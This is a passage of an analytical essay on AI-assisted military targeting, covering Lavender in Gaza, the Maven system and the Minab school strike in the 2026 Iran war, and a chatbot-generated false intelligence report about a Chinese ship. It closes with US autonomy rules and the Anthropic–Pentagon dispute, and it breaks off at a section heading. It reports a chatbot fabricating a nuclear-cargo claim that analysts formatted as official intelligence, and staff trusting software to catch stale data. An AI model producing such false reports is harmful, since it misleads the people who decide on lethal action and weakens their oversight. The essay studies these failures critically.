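Using +972's contested figures, reviewing 37,000 names at 20 seconds each would take about 206 hours. An error rate of 10 per cent would mean 3,700 wrong names. At the Post's lower limit of three minutes per name, the list would take 1,850 hours, and at one hour per name, 37,000 hours. These calculations assume that an officer reviewed every name, which none of the sources claims.

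The army may have had enough staff to spend an hour on each of the 37,000 names. The Post reports that about 300 soldiers staffed the targeting centre around the clock early in the war. If 100 of them had only vetted names, in twelve-hour shifts, this would have taken about a month. At 20 seconds per name, they would have finished in about two hours. The army had other work for these soldiers, and a month is a long time in a war. Still, a longer review would have delayed attacks on junior suspects, not prevented them.

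Listening to a voice for twenty seconds can reveal that a woman is using the phone, but it would not catch any wrongly marked man. B. said the most common error occurred when a Hamas member had given his phone to his son, his older brother or some other man, who would pass the check every time. So would a male police officer or a man who shares a militant's name and nickname.

An hour of review would help only if the officer had evidence to examine. If she saw only a name and a score of 83, she would know no more after an hour than after 20 seconds. With call recordings, photographs and an address, she could find out who was now using the phone and whether he was the man in the file. She might still be unable to tell whether he belonged to an armed group, since membership, unlike a weapon, is not visible in a photograph.

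The Post reports that an individual analyst could double-click on a prediction to see the information behind it, which would make the 20-second review partly a choice not to read available evidence. Senior commanders had less to go on. Their daily intelligence reports did not show whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or from human sources, and a commander who does not know that a finding is a prediction has no reason to ask about its error rate. A former senior official doubted that even the people who wrote the reports always knew the source.

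Officers could have seen the grounds for a recommendation and still missed a mistake. Suppose the file says that a man shares a WhatsApp group with a militant and has changed his phone twice. Both statements may be true of a militant's cousin who is not a militant himself. To find the mistake, the officer needs evidence that the model did not use, such as a report from a human source who knows the man. The old rule requiring two human-derived pieces of intelligence supplied this kind of evidence, so cutting the requirement to one weakened the review even where analysts had as much time as before.

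B. argued for relying on the model anyway. He and everyone around him had lost people on 7 October, and he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. A reviewer overcome by grief or anger may well approve more wrong names, and Sterz and colleagues would say such a reviewer lacks self-control or fitting intentions. But the officers could only approve or reject names the model had marked, so a vengeful officer could not have added names while checking the list. The risk B. describes is greater when officers choose the targets or the threshold themselves.

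### The model's errors and the commanders' choices

Lavender could be wrong about who a person was, and other tools made different mistakes. A tracking program called "Where's Daddy?" alerted officers when a marked man entered his family's home, but +972 reports that he had sometimes left before the bomb fell, and officers had not checked. One unit estimated how many people remained in a building with a formula based on the number of phones connecting to a nearby tower. The building got a green light if the estimate was 25 per cent of its normal occupancy or less. A soldier in the unit told the Post that the formula did not count children without phones or anyone whose battery had run out. Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four digital tools the Israeli military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

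Civilian deaths also resulted from decisions that no model made. +972's sources said that before the war, the army attacked only senior commanders in their homes. After 7 October, it made every member of Hamas's armed wing a target regardless of rank, and routinely bombed them at home, where they were easier to find. It used unguided bombs on junior suspects to save expensive ones. Two officers told +972 that during the first weeks, the army allowed strikes expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior suspect. B. said that this limit fell to five at one point and then rose again. For a senior commander, the limit could exceed 100.

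The IDF disputes this too, saying that its procedures require a separate judgment on each strike, weighing the expected civilian harm against the military advantage, and do not permit approval by category. It told the Post that its tools had reduced civilian harm and made the human-led process more accurate. However, the Israeli group Breaking the Silence, which collects soldiers' testimonies, also gives a figure of about 15 civilians for a low-level Hamas member. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the IDF, told the Post that in 2014 the army accepted one civilian death for a high-level target. Peter Gersten, an American general, said that the limit for a low-level commander in the campaign against Islamic State was typically zero.

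These limits could matter more than Lavender's accuracy. In ten strikes on junior suspects, an error rate of 10 per cent would mean one strike on the wrong man. A limit of 15 other deaths per strike would allow up to 150 in the same ten strikes. The actual number may have been lower, but even a perfect check of Lavender's names might have prevented only a small share of the deaths. +972 attributes thousands of deaths to the AI program's decisions, but by its own evidence, many of those people died because commanders had decided to bomb homes and had accepted the deaths of the families inside.

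The two causes also reinforced each other. Without automation, the army could hardly have extended strikes on individuals from a few dozen senior commanders to tens of thousands of people. Once the list existed, adding to it took little effort. One officer told +972 that he had added about 1,200 new targets to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. He later considered this a serious decision for someone of his rank. A human made the decision, but nobody above him had to approve it.

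### Disclosures in 2025 and 2026

An army database that +972 disclosed in August 2025 listed about 8,900 members of the two armed wings as dead or probably dead by May of that year. The Gaza Health Ministry's total at that time was 53,000. On those figures, at least 83 per cent of the dead were civilians. The true share may differ, because the database omits fighters whom the army could not name and the ministry's total may be too low. The IDF at first did not dispute the data, but three weeks later it told the Guardian that the figures were incorrect, without explaining how.

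This proportion covers deaths from every kind of attack, including those of a family killed beside a correctly identified fighter, so it does not measure Lavender's error rate. Comparing names would be more informative about the model, because it would show how many of the people Lavender marked also appear on the intelligence list, but +972 obtained only the numbers.

In 2026 the debate turned to whether such a system can be lawful. *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak on the German news site netzpolitik.org, discusses an analysis that finds that Lavender breaches international humanitarian law. As the title suggests, whoever sets a threshold accepts in advance that some names will be wrong, but every method of identifying fighters produces errors, including a purely human one. The law requires attackers to do everything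 feasible to verify a target, so the legal objection to Lavender is strongest where the army knew the error rate and had stopped looking for the errors.

Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. Green makes a similar objection to civilian algorithms, arguing that a nominal reviewer helps to justify a flawed tool. The IDF would answer that the decisions were real, because an analyst, an intelligence officer and a commander each had to agree. But three approvals add little to one if the analyst checked only a voice and the other two relied on the analyst. The IDF could test its claim by counting how many of Lavender's names its analysts rejected and recording why, but it has given no such figure in its public statements.

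## The Minab school strike and the false report on a Chinese ship in the 2026 Iran war

The dispute over Lavender is largely about how long officers spent on each name. Two American decisions during the 2026 war with Iran depended more on whether anyone rechecked the intelligence behind a recommendation. On 28 February, the first day of the war, US missiles hit an elementary school in the southern city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The military's target database still listed the site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful armed force. That spring, US forces also prepared to board a Chinese ship because an intelligence report, which an analyst had produced with a chatbot, wrongly claimed that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Officials re-examined the intelligence shortly before the boarding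 and cancelled the operation.

### How the Maven Smart System works

The Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, combines intelligence from many sources and helps commanders choose targets and weapons. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to search drone footage for militants' hideouts. Google worked on the project until it withdrew in 2018 under pressure from its employees.

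*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how US forces used Maven. The system merges radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into a single picture of the battlefield. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said commanders previously had to consult eight or nine separate systems. Users can ask for lists of targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance. Maven then proposes a unit, a weapon and a line of attack, and a commander can select a strike package by clicking on the screen. After the strike, the system reviews damage reports and produces new target lists.

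Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* explains that possible targets enter Maven in at least two ways. Some of Maven's AI models detect objects in satellite images. Maven also searches existing records, including the military databases of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). The school in Minab entered as a possible target from a database. An approver can check a detected missile launcher against the satellite image, but a database entry may record only what an analyst concluded years ago. A current image can expose a mistake in the entry, but only if someone requests the image.

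Several people handle a target before anyone fires at it. In the sequence Defense One describes, citing Shashank Joshi of The Economist, a commander asks for options, and intelligence staff compile thousands of possible targets along with "no strike" lists of buildings such as schools. A specialist matches the targets with munitions, and a lawyer advises on the consequences of striking them. Planners then turn the target database into a war plan, and operations staff use the plan to write orders for the units. A no-strike list protects a school only if the people who compile it know that the building is a school.

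Pentagon policy requires humans to select all targets. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command (Centcom), which ran the campaign, said that AI tools help leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". Nothing in the published accounts of the Minab strike suggests that the software launched it without human approval. The Pentagon may therefore be entirely right about who decides, but that doesn't establish how much the people involved knew about what they were approving.

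Accounts differ on the role of Claude, Anthropic's language model. Defense One calls it an add-on that helps Maven's other parts work together and simplifies the operator's tasks, without recommending targets itself. According to Klare, the Pentagon merged Claude with Maven in late 2024, and commanders can use the combined system to generate and rank target lists. The accounts may differ partly over what counts as a recommendation. If an officer asks Claude for the most important radar stations and it assembles the answer from other modules, the officer still receives a ranked list. Neither account links Claude specifically to the choice of the school. The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic from military work in a dispute over autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance.

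### What the figures for speed measure

In a 2024 study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Emelia Probasco reported that about 20 people using Maven could match a targeting operation that had employed more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Her comparison covers staffing but not whether the smaller team would catch as many mistakes.

The most detailed account of the preparations for the Iran war is *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published by the Los Angeles Times and based on interviews with officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry. In past conflicts, staff needed hours to list proposed targets and assess how the targets fitted an operation's aims. Before the attack on Iran, they used Maven to do much of this work in several minutes.

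The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Maven, with Claude embedded in it, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Bloomberg reports that US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The similar figures do not show that commanders accepted every suggestion, since they may have rejected some and added targets from elsewhere. Nobody has published an override rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers reject or change.

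Planners had chosen many of the targets in advance, so the rate of a thousand strikes in a day, or one about every 86 seconds, does not show how long anyone had to review a target. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI* cites a Washington Post report that officials added hundreds of locations to the potential target lists in the weeks before the war. The time available to review each one depended on how many analysts worked on the lists, which the published reports do not disclose. The pace after the first day was also high. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

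Maven speeds up some parts of the work more than others. Software can sort a thousand entries by importance very quickly, but checking whether each entry is still true may require a recent satellite image and someone who knows what to look for in it. If sorting gets much faster and the number of people checking stays the same, unchecked entries accumulate.

### The outdated entry

The school stood on land that had once belonged to a Guard naval base. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, a satellite image from 2013 shows the school and the base in one compound, and one from 2016 shows a fence between them and a separate entrance for the school. By 2018, commercial satellite images showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. A Reuters investigation, republished in The Business Standard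 as *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, found that the school also had a website and had been visible online for years.

At least one American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in 2019 in a digital intelligence tool, but the tool was not linked to the official database from which the military develops its targets. The Decoder identifies this database as MIDB, which dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. The DIA plans to replace it with an automated system called MARS, but is years behind schedule. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. A DIA spokesperson did not directly address the flaws or the delay, and referred to the thorough work of the agency's analysts.

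Staff reviewed the building several times after the analyst wrote the note, but nobody corrected the database. The published accounts do not describe what these reviews involved. The reviewers may all have consulted the same record. Suppose five reviewers each have an even chance of noticing that a site's use has changed. If each examines fresh evidence independently, all five will miss the change only about 3 per cent of the time. If they all read only the same outdated entry, all five will miss it, and adding more reviewers would not help.

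The New York Times reported that targeting officials relied on satellite images about seven years old, which would date them to about 2019. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* adds that these images did not show the school. But by 2019 the walls had been up for at least a year and the play markings were visible in commercial images. The official images may have been older than reported or less clear, or the people who used them may not have recognised a school because the entry led them to expect a military base. If they failed to recognise it, newer images alone might not have prevented the mistake. Investigators found that the staff involved remained highly confident throughout that the site was a Guard facility.

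The procedure failed Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition because it classified the site as military even though children were present. The law does not require complete knowledge, but the United States already had the evidence needed here, which was also on the public internet.

### What Maven contributed

In March, US officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, and blamed human error in wartime. Bloomberg later reported a larger role for Maven. Staff entered the Minab site into the system with its old classification, along with other potential targets, and the site was among those recommended for the first day. The Guard's naval division was a high priority for Centcom because planners wanted to paralyse Iran's military before it could respond.

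This account shows that Maven handled the entry, but not that an AI model nominated the school. A model may have ranked the site highly because of its naval label, or a planner may have filtered the list for naval facilities or picked the site by hand in the software. Whichever happened, people had supplied the false label, and Maven had not discovered the site by itself. Even a perfectly accurate ranking of Guard naval facilities would have included the school, because the database listed it as one.

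Officials involved in the inquiry also found that some Centcom staff relied too much on Maven's AI, expecting it to flag stale information or inconsistencies in the intelligence. The officials could not say why. Staff who assume this, as is natural with software that combines more than 150 data inputs, treat the absence of a warning as evidence that the data are sound. The resulting mistake, an error of omission in Green's terms, is harder to notice than following a bad recommendation because a reviewer has no particular output to question.

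Palantir said that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence that its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts told Bloomberg that the government is primarily responsible for data quality, and that users often come to understand such tools differently from the contract's terms. Palantir may be right about the contract, but someone at Centcom still had to know that Maven was not checking the data and make sure that a person did. On the evidence so far, the staff who expected Maven to check the data had not been corrected by their superiors or by Palantir.

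After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work said the functions had already caught some anomalies. Some targeting experts also want an automatic comparison with public services such as Google Maps. This could well have flagged the school, which had a public website. But it would also give staff more reason to trust Maven when no flag appears, so someone would have to measure how many errors the new functions miss.

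### Target vetting and the warnings

Target vetting, which is optional under US doctrine, checks whether the intelligence behind a proposed target is accurate. Centcom reviewed its targets before the war, but The Decoder reports that it remains unclear whether anyone initiated formal vetting. A former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting for strikes on the first day of a new campaign.

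Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who once led Project Maven, said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that the targeting profession had withered during two decades of counterterrorism, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to fill the posts. If he is right, the military would need people who can vet targets as well as a rule that makes vetting compulsory. Vetting that only confirmed what MIDB contained would still have approved the school as a target.

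In July 2026 CNN reported, citing three sources, that senior officials had also been warned more directly, in messages saying that the intelligence behind the target list was out of date. According to Common Dreams's summary of the report, the sources said that commanders bypassed the warnings for reasons of "expediency". Analysts had been unable to update all the entries before the strikes began.

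A general warning like this is less useful than the analyst's note from 2019, because a commander learns from it only that some entries are wrong, not which ones. Staff could still respond by checking the entries with the oldest confirmed observations first, or by leaving unconfirmed entries out of the first wave. The checks need not take long. If each took an analyst 30 minutes, 1,000 targets would require 500 hours, which 50 analysts could finish in ten hours. Some sites would take much longer, and Centcom may not have had 50 qualified analysts to spare. But because buildings do not move, analysts could have checked them weeks before the attack.

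The best argument against such a delay is the need for surprise. The planners wanted to hit Iran's forces before those forces could respond, and a missile launcher left off the list on the first day might fire on the second. This argument is weaker for a pre-planned strike on a building. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that rushing to hit pre-planned targets is different from acting under attack, especially when the attacker chooses when to begin. Unlike the Patriot crews, the planners of the Iran campaign were short of time because their own government had demanded an overwhelming opening assault.

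A review by Centcom's civilian-harm team would have been another chance to question the label. Such teams map the civilians around a target, estimate how many are present and look for less dangerous ways to strike. The Pentagon had expanded them after a drone strike on a misidentified target killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth later cut them by roughly 90 per cent, and Centcom's team shrank from ten people to one. The team did not review the Minab site. Officials told Bloomberg that this was partly because of the cuts and partly because commanders chose not to involve the team in planning. The review was not compulsory, though it had become routine in recent years. It is uncertain whether it would have caught the mistake, but mapping civilians gives the team a reason to check who uses a building, which a specialist matching a target with a missile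 does not have.

### The death toll and the investigations

Reports on the number of dead vary with their date and source. Bloomberg puts the total at more than 150, including at least 123 children. The most detailed count comes from the general prosecutor in Minab, quoted by DeCamp (2026), in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*. In early April the prosecutor gave a final toll of 156:

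- 120 students, of whom 73 were boys and 47 were girls;
- 26 female teachers and the unborn child of one of them;
- seven parents;
- a school bus driver and a technician from a nearby clinic.

Higher totals appeared before and after this count. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* gave at least 165 deaths, Defense One gave 175, and Klare, writing in May, gave more than 170. The Iranian news agency Fars, as cited in Kayhan's *پنتاگون در ساعات اول حمله میناب از نقش آمریکا آگاه بود*, counted 168 dead, of whom about 120 were students. The estimates therefore differ much more in the number of adults than in the number of children. The best-supported total is 156, because the prosecutor's figures are itemised and he described them as final, but no independent body has published a list of names to check it against. By his count, most of the students who died were boys, although many reports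 call the building a girls' school.

The number of missiles is also uncertain. Just Security reported in March that three had struck the compound. Officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry later told Bloomberg that two Tomahawks hit the school building and its grounds. Satellite images showed signs of at least seven explosions along a line of about 325 metres that included the school, so the counts may differ partly because the same attack hit other buildings.

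The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, though some Pentagon staff knew within hours that its missiles had hit the school. President Trump first suggested that Iran was to blame, then said in July that nobody would ever be able to say what had happened. Centcom began a formal investigation in March, and officials say it has been nearly complete for several months. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in mid-October that advisers to Hegseth intended to withhold the findings until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. A Pentagon official said that the investigation was still under way. The House version of the annual defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it.

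Outsiders therefore know about the inquiry mostly from officials who spoke anonymously. Some of them may want to shift blame towards the software, the budget cuts or another part of the military. The old classification is the best-supported part of their account, because satellite images confirm that the site had changed and several news organisations independently reported the outdated data. The claim that staff relied too much on Maven is harder to assess without the computer logs that the investigators examined.

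Human Rights Watch (2026) argued in March that the preliminary findings showed the strike violated the laws of war even if nobody had meant to attack a school, since the military had clearly not taken all feasible precautions. In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime, and said the failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that the mission's report is not binding but could serve as evidence in an international court.

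Both judgments concern the duty to verify, under which a mistaken belief does not excuse an attacker who could have corrected it. On this view, a commander has to show what the person who approved each target did to find out whether the building was still a military one. The approval alone does not meet the duty. If CNN's report of the warnings is accurate, it would be important evidence against the commanders, because it would mean they knew the list was unreliable when they used it.

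### The false report on the Chinese ship

The near-boarding of the Chinese ship became public on 18 September 2026, when CNN published Lillis and Cohen (2026), *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. The many reports in other outlets all relied on CNN and its unnamed sources. Neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific, where the underlying intelligence originated, responded to CNN's questions.

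Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* reports that an analyst at Special Operations Command, which oversees the US military's elite units, asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot wrongly identified some of the cargo as components linked to a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and military aircraft were in the air by the time officials examined the report more closely and discovered that the analyst had used a chatbot and that it had misidentified the cargo. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* adds that officials halted the operation before any action at sea and that the ship continued its voyage.

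One of CNN's sources called the report "entirely false" and said it had almost started a war. No one can know how China would have reacted. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, so readers also have to take the officials' word that the chatbot was wrong.

The summaries differ on how the chatbot got its information. According to Ynetnews, the system combined open sources with signals intelligence from government databases. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* says the analyst supplied this mixture. An analyst who chose the material had already seen the evidence and could have compared the answer with it, but if the chatbot retrieved the documents itself, the analyst may not have known which ones it used and would have had to find them first. CNN also could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial or a government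 product. A former senior official told CNN that the distinction might not matter much, because the government's internal tools are mostly copies of commercial ones.

The formatting probably did more damage than it would in ordinary office work, because military readers expect an analyst to have weighed the sources behind a standard intelligence report. If the commanders had received a chatbot's answer in a chat window, they might have asked where the claim came from. The second use of AI removed this cue without adding evidence. Senior Israeli commanders had a similar problem with their daily intelligence reports in Gaza.

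An analyst could also have misread the manifest without AI, and intelligence services made false claims about nuclear weapons long before chatbots existed. But the chatbot reduced the work needed to produce a report that looked finished. Veteran intelligence officials told CNN that the technology puts analysts under pressure to write and distribute intelligence quickly, and that younger analysts may trust it too readily. One source said that similar false outputs had appeared elsewhere in the intelligence community but gave no number, so it is unclear how common they are or how many reached a commander.

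### Why officials caught one mistake and missed the other

The two errors arose at different stages. In the Minab case, people had recorded a false classification, and the software passed it on. In the ship case, the AI generated a false report from intelligence that may have been accurate. Better data might have saved the school but would not necessarily have prevented the false report. A more accurate chatbot might have prevented the report without correcting the false classification in MIDB.

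Both errors reached the people in charge through official sources, which discouraged questions. The official database listed the school as a Guard facility, and an official report contained the nuclear claim. The person approving each action could have read everything on the screen and found nothing wrong. The mistakes became visible only when someone checked the text against the underlying evidence, such as a recent photograph or the manifest. Without such corroboration, approval cannot correct bad data, however many people approve.

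CNN's sources do not explain why officials reexamined the ship report, but the circumstances suggest some reasons. Boarding a Chinese ship was a single decision with obvious risks, so it probably attracted the attention of senior people who could ask for the original intelligence. The claim was also specific, so someone could check whether the manifest supported a conclusion about nuclear components. The forces involved could still turn back when officials discovered the error.

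Two of these advantages also existed at Minab. The claim that a building belonged to the Guard was just as specific, and the play markings and the website contradicted it. Commanders could also have removed the site from the list at any time before launch. But the school did not get individual attention, because it was one of more than a thousand targets and nothing about its entry looked unusual. The analyst who had written the note in 2019 and the civilian-harm team might have given a commander a reason to look more closely, but neither had access to the planning.

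This explanation is partly a guess, and it could give too much credit to the people who saved the ship. They examined the report only after the aircraft had taken off. If they had done so an hour later, the ship might have become a second example of approval without corroboration. The ship is also a single case. The public usually learns about errors that officials catch through leaks, and about errors they miss when the damage is too great to hide. We can't use these cases to estimate the detection rate, which is the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers reject.

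High stakes do not ensure that the existing checks work. The stakes at Minab were high, but nobody approving the list could see that. A rule that requires extra scrutiny for dangerous decisions protects only against dangers that the reviewer already recognises. At Minab, it would have helped more to show when someone last confirmed each entry. For the report on the ship, it would have helped to label the analysis as written by a chatbot. The commander could have used either piece of information without understanding how the software works.

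US officials told CNN that different parts of the military and the intelligence agencies use different AI tools under inconsistent instructions, with no single set of rules for verifying the tools' output before someone acts on it. A person familiar with military policy said there are also no clear guidelines to ensure that a human in the decision process prevents civilian deaths or attacks on friendly forces. The analyst at Special Operations Command may therefore have broken no rule by sending out the report without saying a chatbot had helped write it.

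## Pentagon rules on human judgment and the dispute with Anthropic

The US military has no common rules for verifying what an AI tool produces. The Pentagon's rule on human judgment, Directive 3000.09, governs weapons and places few requirements on software that only recommends a target. The law of armed conflict is broader because it obliges anyone who plans an attack to verify the target, whatever tools they use. In 2026 the Pentagon fought Anthropic in court over limits on the military use of its language model, Claude. Anthropic wanted to keep Claude out of fully autonomous weapons, but its limits would not have stopped Claude from helping to find targets that an officer then approves.

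### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) is the current version of the directive and replaced one from 2012. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate", and Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for missing the chance to clarify it. A flexible standard has a practical justification, since a crew facing a missile cannot deliberate as long as the planners of an air strike. But the directive does not specify how closely a commander should examine a particular target.

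The phrase does not require a human in the loop either. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that a person must decide how, when, where and why to use a weapon, which may then operate by itself. The directive sorts weapons by what the operator does:

| Type of weapon | The operator's part | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Activates the weapon, which then selects and attacks targets | Required, with a few exceptions |
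| Operator-supervised autonomous | Can also step in and stop an attack | Required, except for certain defensive uses |
| Semi-autonomous | Selects the targets that the weapon attacks | Not required |

In a senior review, three top officials examine a weapon before formal development begins, and three examine it again before the armed forces receive it. They must verify, among other things, that the weapon operates within the time and area its commander intended, and that if it cannot, it breaks off the attack or prompts the operator for further input. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

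One exception covers supervised systems that defend bases or crewed ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, if they fire at equipment rather than people. Patriot and Aegis appear to fit this description, so the weapons involved in the 1988 and 2003 shootdowns would probably not need a senior review today. They would still need realistic testing and trained operators.

### Software that only recommends a target

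The directive applies only to weapon systems, so it may not cover a program such as Maven, which ranks targets for a commander but does not fire weapons. However, the Pentagon's dictionary defines a weapon system broadly, as one or more weapons together with the equipment and personnel needed to use them. A lawyer could argue that targeting software connected to a missile unit is part of a weapon system.

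Even then, the software would fall into the least regulated category. A semi-autonomous system may draw an operator's attention to potential targets and prioritize selected ones, as long as the operator keeps control over which targets to attack. The operator has to choose something specific, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks rather than a model of tank. A weapon told to attack every missile launcher it finds would therefore not qualify as semi-autonomous, but an officer could approve fifty individual launchers from a list without opening any of their files. The directive defines selecting a target as identifying it for attack, and does not specify what the operator must know about it first.

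The provision most relevant to opaque recommendations calls for technology and data sources that "relevant personnel" can audit and explain. If someone had applied it to the database behind the Minab strike, they might have asked how old the school's entry was. But the relevant personnel could be engineers or testers, and the officer who approves the target might never see their findings.

The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020, also apply to recommendation software. They require staff to use "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and to have an "appropriate understanding" of the technology. They cover more systems than the weapons rules but are no more precise.

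### New documents in 2026

By law, the Pentagon must notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive. In May 2026, Lyngaas reported for CNN that the 2023 version was still in effect (*The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*). In July, Tan was still urging an update because people cannot agree on what an autonomous weapon is (*The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, 2026).

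On 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy and ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services. The clause prevents suppliers from adding their own limits, which leaves the law and the Pentagon's internal rules as the main restraints on how the military uses a model.

In April, the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without announcing the change. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* describes a new chapter on the future, which envisages a move from systems in which a person initiates actions (a human in the loop) to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" (a human on the loop). The chapter also suggests that the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems. The doctrine warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas, and Mail.ru's *Bloomberg* adds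 that it tells the military not to rely too heavily on AI outputs without human oversight.

The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This may well be true of current practice, and the chapter concerns the future. But the directive permits autonomous weapons, so it does not guarantee that this will remain true. The difference between current practice and what the directive allows could soon matter more. In December, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported on preparations for a new command that Hegseth had proposed two months earlier.

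Hegseth assured the Senate that "humans make decisions". But witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September said that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The Minab strike supports their view, since nothing suggests that anyone skipped the approval.

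### The duty to verify a target

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires people who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is not civilian. They must also choose weapons and tactics that minimise harm to civilians, and refrain from an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. If it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one, they must cancel or suspend the attack.

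The United States signed the Protocol but never ratified it, and Israel has not joined it. The International Committee of the Red Cross regards the duty to verify as customary law, which binds states even if they have not accepted the treaty. The United States does not regard every detail of the Protocol as customary law, but it accepts that its forces must take feasible precautions to protect civilians. Lyngaas notes that commanders have this responsibility whatever technology they use.

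States generally take "feasible" to mean what is practicable at the time, given all the circumstances, including military ones. The Patriot crew, with one minute to decide, was therefore required to check less than planners who had weeks. Feasibility also depends on earlier choices about staff and pace. General Michael Kurilla, who ran Central Command until 2025, said the command had built a system able to attack more than a thousand targets every 24 hours. If a command increases the number of strikes without adding people to verify the targets, it creates a shortage of time that it may later cite as an excuse for checking less.

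The law allows a commander to rely on intelligence that others have gathered, as long as the reliance is reasonable. It does not require him to understand how a model works. Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told CNN that investigators of the Minab strike would apply this test of reasonableness to the intelligence and to the output of any AI system involved. According to Lyngaas, the commander or his advisers must also know where the information comes from.

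A commander who cannot inspect the grounds for a recommendation can still ask when someone last confirmed the claim, what evidence apart from the model supports it, and how often the model has been wrong about targets of this kind. If his staff cannot answer and there is time to find out, but he approves the strike at once, he would struggle to argue that he had done everything feasible. A low overall error rate helps his case but does not excuse him from an easy check of the individual target.

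### What Anthropic refused

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the contract dispute. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, which prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans.

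Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could cause. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it found Anthropic's terms unacceptable.

The Pentagon objected to a private company limiting what the armed forces may lawfully do. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that no supplier would hold a veto over his department. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, stated in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for permission to make an exception. If so, someone at Anthropic could have delayed an urgent operation while knowing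 far less about it than the commander. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy.

Hegseth gave the company until 27 February to agree. When it refused, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. This label allows the Pentagon to exclude a supplier from sensitive systems, and Congress created it to guard against sabotage and subversion. The formal designations followed in early March under two statutes. Anthropic challenged one designation in California and the other in Washington.

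### Two rulings

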